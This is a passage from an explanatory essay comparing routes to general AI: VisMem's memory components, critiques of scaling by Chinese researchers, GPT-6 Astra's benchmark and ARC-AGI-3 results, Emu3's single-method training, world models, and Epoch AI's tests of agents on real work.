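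$$\Delta S = S(\text{with memory}) - S(\text{without memory})$$

where $S$ is the score for the answer. In the second, they fixed the memory components and trained the model to decide when to use them. It lost points when the other type of memory would have given a better answer, or when the answer was worse than the average of its attempts.

The main test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on twelve benchmarks. Its average score rose from 54.5 to 65.5. The best rival method, Vision-R1, trained the model directly and reached 62.5, only 3 points lower, so part of the rise probably comes from extra training of any kind.

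The biggest gain was on MV-Math, a set of maths problems with pictures, where the score rose from 18.9 to 41.4. Short-term memory alone gave 29.6 and long-term memory alone gave 36.1, so the two types seem to help in partly different ways. Using memory at every opportunity reduced the score to 17.5, slightly worse than having no memory. The same happened on two of the other three benchmarks in that experiment. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing when to use memory.

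VisMem also improved eight other models, with 3 to 38 billion parameters. The larger models gained less on many benchmarks, perhaps because they made fewer of the mistakes that memory corrects. But even the largest model gained 21.2 points on MV-Math.

Another experiment is close to a direct test of synergy. Yu and colleagues trained VisMem on only two datasets and tested it on four benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. It beat the same base model without the extra learning on all four, by 6.9 to 20.2 points, so a larger base model can't explain the result. The new memory components may explain part of it, and the original model may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. Still, the result is better evidence of transfer than a win over an unrelated specialist model.

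The word "memory" could mislead. VisMem's long-term memory is knowledge its components learned in training, and its short-term memory is more like a second look at the picture, so a robot with VisMem wouldn't remember tomorrow where you put the glasses today. The analogy with the brain is loose too. Yu and colleagues drew on a psychological theory that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems, and they treated the short-term one as mainly visual. But people also use short-term memory for things they never see, such as a phone number they have just heard.

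### Memory for agents

An agent may work for hours, so it also needs to remember what it has already tried. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the usual solution. The agent keeps recent material in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, and stores the rest in a database. It then searches the database for entries similar in meaning to its current problem.

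Such an agent records events accurately but, according to the survey, lacks the human ability to form abstractions from them. A robot might have forty separate notes about glasses that fell when it pulled a napkin and still have no general rule about pulling napkins.

Yan is the last of six authors on G-Memory, a paper on hierarchical memory for systems in which several agents work together. *Memory Tax* (2026), a paper on the net value of agent memory, cites G-Memory. G-Memory's first author, Guibin Zhang, also worked on VisMem.

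## How do these routes stand up to criticism and to recent results?

In 2017 Yan called deep learning an indispensable part of most solutions, but not a complete solution. Researchers still argue about this, though they now usually debate whether making large language models bigger will lead to AGI. The best-known Chinese critics of the idea that it will were addressing the whole field rather than Yan.

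### Is scaling enough?

Zhu Songchun, a Peking University professor, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that language models trained on big data are a dead end. In *朱松纯两万字演讲*, a speech published in July, Zhu (2026) argued that a language model only matches statistical patterns in sequences of words and has no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect. He thinks people mistake its fluency for general intelligence.

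Zhu also rejects the idea that AGI will emerge once the data, the model and the computing power are large enough. He thinks intelligence comes from internal values that drive a creature to explore and create, as when a curious toddler opens a drawer unprompted. A language model, in his view, passively fits the data it receives.

Zhu would instead pursue several routes at once, including modelling human cognition and learning from "small data", according to CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a summary of a January 2025 interview. He also regards the emphasis on big data and chips as an American narrative that draws the world's capital to the United States. That might explain why companies promote scaling, but it is little evidence of whether scaling works. Zhu has an interest here too, since his institute exists to pursue other approaches.

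Other leading Chinese researchers share some of his doubts. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected their statements in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tang Jie, who founded the language model company Zhipu, said scaling still had a long way to go but would not guarantee AGI. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, thought the models wasted computing power and could not truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said the models reasoned poorly and could not detect their own errors.

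Hannas and colleagues also reviewed 63 papers by Chinese researchers and listed 24 that dealt with such weaknesses. They picked the 24 as examples, so the list shows that the doubts exist but not how common they are. Some of the papers try to repair language models, which suggests that those researchers don't consider the models a dead end.

They judged that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and saw no theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge from predicting the next word. Results from 2026 count against the first claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved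 solutions. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to convert it into a computer-checkable form and verify it. The internal model can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found it before.

But these results don't show that scaling alone is enough. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as well as the initial training on large amounts of data. Zhu's narrower claim, that adding parameters to existing models will not produce AGI, could still be true. It would matter less, though, if the only other thing needed were a training method that the companies already use.

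A mathematics problem also can't test Zhu's point about exploration, because someone has already stated the question. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games, comes closer to testing it because the games have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two earlier models. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

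ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The two scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but this explains little of the gap:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps hidden reasoning |
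|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, so most of the gap seems to come from memory, a weakness that Yan's co-authored work on agents addresses. The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness, but the higher score is a fairer comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves.

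ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models have no understanding of cause and effect, because a player who didn't understand the controls would waste many moves.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and set goals, unlike most of life. Astra also played only because the testers told it to. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu's standard for general AI includes a system's ability to generate its own tasks. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that. The usual definition of AGI doesn't require it, so a machine that could do nearly everything people asked would count even if it never thought of anything to do itself.

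### One model for every kind of data

Huang Tiejun, who wanted to copy the brain when he appeared with Yan in 2017, now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He thinks the route to AGI is to have one model learn every kind of data the way language models learn text. His main evidence is a BAAI model described in *Emu3* (2024).

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Emu3 does the same with pictures. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 cells and assigns each cell one of 32,768 codes, which turns the picture into a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Four frames of video at that size also take 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses time as well as space.

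The team then joined the caption and the picture into one sequence, with markers to show where the picture starts and where each row ends. If the caption comes first, the model learns to draw what a text describes. In some of the training data they put the caption last, so that the model would learn to describe what it sees. Either way it has a single task, which is to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

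Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. The loss $L$ is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for text and 0.5 for pictures and video. Without this difference, pictures would dominate the training, because a picture has thousands of tokens and its caption may have only thirty.

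This method uses a lot of tokens. Emu3's context window holds 131,072, which fits at most 128 frames of that size, or about five seconds of video at 24 frames a second.

Most image generators of the time used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. In a test with 100 prompts and three voters for each, Emu3 beat SDXL, a well-known diffusion model, and roughly matched OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Emu3 scored 0.66 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches its description, while SDXL scored 0.55 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74. Emu3 also answered questions about pictures better than LLaVA-1.6, a model of similar size.

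So the single method was competitive in 2024, though not the best at everything. After the shared training, the team fine-tuned the model separately for generating pictures and for understanding them. The results show that one method can teach both skills, which is a weaker finding than one finished model excelling at both.

Huang goes much further in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a translated interview from 2026, saying that people have found the path to AGI and that AGI already exists to some extent. He argues that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, so predicting the next token is close to the essence of intelligence. He also points out that BAAI adapted Emu3 to control a robot, and that the adapted model did as well as specialised models on a test of long sequences of actions.

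He disagrees that scaling is reaching its limits, because he thinks only language data is running out. He would add scientific measurements to the training data, down to the interactions of molecules. BAAI's next model, *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. Huang says it began to predict physical events better as it grew.

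His argument that this method can handle every kind of data is fairly convincing, because almost anything a computer stores can become a sequence of tokens. He also calls it the only universal path, but Emu3's results don't show that. Even *Emu3.5* departs from strict next-token prediction. Its team converted the trained model into one that predicts in both directions, which made it much faster without making it worse.

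Hannas and colleagues doubt that more kinds of data help at all. They think pictures and sound change a model's input and output but don't fundamentally add to its intelligence. The General-Level results give them some support, since no other kind of data significantly helped with language. But a robot needs sight even if sight doesn't improve its language, so their argument is stronger against multimodality as a source of reasoning than against multimodality in general.

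### Are world models necessary?

An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, compares ChatGPT to someone who has read every swimming textbook, and says a world model is for getting into the water. Chen interviewed An and Huang for *世界模型,人工智能的下一个前沿?* around the BAAI conference in June 2026, where a robot put a plastic bag in a rubbish bin. A bag is awkward to pick up because it changes shape. A technician said that robots without a world model sometimes had to grab it several times, while this robot predicted the results of several grips before choosing one.

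The main difficulty is long predictions. A world model predicts one step, then treats its own prediction as the starting point for the next, so any mistake becomes part of what it reasons from. Suppose it is following an orange as it rolls across a crowded table. Each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$, because an orange in slightly the wrong place will bounce off the bottles at slightly the wrong angle. After $n$ steps the error is

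$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

With made-up values of $\varepsilon = 1$ millimetre and $a = 1.1$, the prediction is off by 16 millimetres after ten steps and 1.16 metres after fifty. If the errors added up without growing, the prediction would be off by only 5 centimetres after fifty steps.

In generated video, this blurs the picture and makes objects vanish or move in impossible ways. An said that we had built an AI that can dream, but the dream was not yet stable or physically realistic enough. A robot can partly avoid the problem by looking again every few steps, which replaces the prediction with a fresh observation. That should be enough for putting a bag in a bin, but it helps much less if the robot must choose today between plans that take a week to carry out.

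An thought in June that world models were close to becoming usable systems but still some way from mature, large-scale use. His best example of practical use was Waymo, which had adapted a Google DeepMind world model to generate rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, for training self-driving cars. Huang said that development was still at an early stage relative to the goal of a robot that can cope anywhere. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, said it was still unclear how much world models would help robots. The robots at the conference still could not change a duvet cover.

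Companies are working on the problem of long predictions. Li reports that Kunlun's Matrix-Game 3.0 adds memory to a world model to keep long scenes consistent. There is no sign that Yan worked on that model.

None of this settles whether AGI needs a separate world model. An called world models a core piece of the puzzle, because an intelligence that does not understand the physical world is hardly complete. He also said language models were far from exhausted, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, so it made a small world model as it played. That works when a few exact rules describe everything that can happen, but it would be much harder to write down the rules for how a plastic bag moves in a breeze.

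### How far have agents come?

OpenAI says that Astra handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested claims like this on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round of tests in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

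*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Despite this score, they completed none of the tasks, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. For example, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, but it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra reported this as an important finding about those models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

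Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

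If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Fable gained about 17 points from one version to the next, which is fast. The average also leaves out some progress, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But the test is small and based on one organisation's idea of good work, and an accountancy firm might get quite different results.

A larger test of freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, gives a similar result. The AI succeeds only if human judges think its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test began. Two newer versions have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

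AI can solve nearly all of a set of very difficult mathematics problems and still fail to design a clear chart. One explanation is that a computer can check a proof, which gives the model a reliable signal to learn from, while nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. If that is the main obstacle, agents will improve most slowly at the work that is hardest to grade.

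### Brain-inspired designs

Some researchers in the CSET report favor an approach based on biology. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a general AI platform from spiking networks. He believes AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial to humans only if it mirrors the brain's structure and workings, and the way they evolved. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, also of the Academy, are less absolute. They think language models could grow toward AGI by interacting with the world, but that today's networks do not imitate the brain's many types of neuron or its selective connections. They would like to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard and computationally intensive way of adjusting a network's weights, with rules closer to those of real nerve cells.

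Hannas and colleagues argue that this work could give China an advantage, and note that brain-inspired ideas have succeeded before. Their examples are deep learning, which they trace to how the brain processes what it senses, and reinforcement learning, which resembles learning from rewards. Both show that borrowing a general idea from the brain can work, but they don't support copying its structure closely. GPT-6 Astra uses both methods, so they count at least as much in favour of the language models that Hannas and colleagues criticise.
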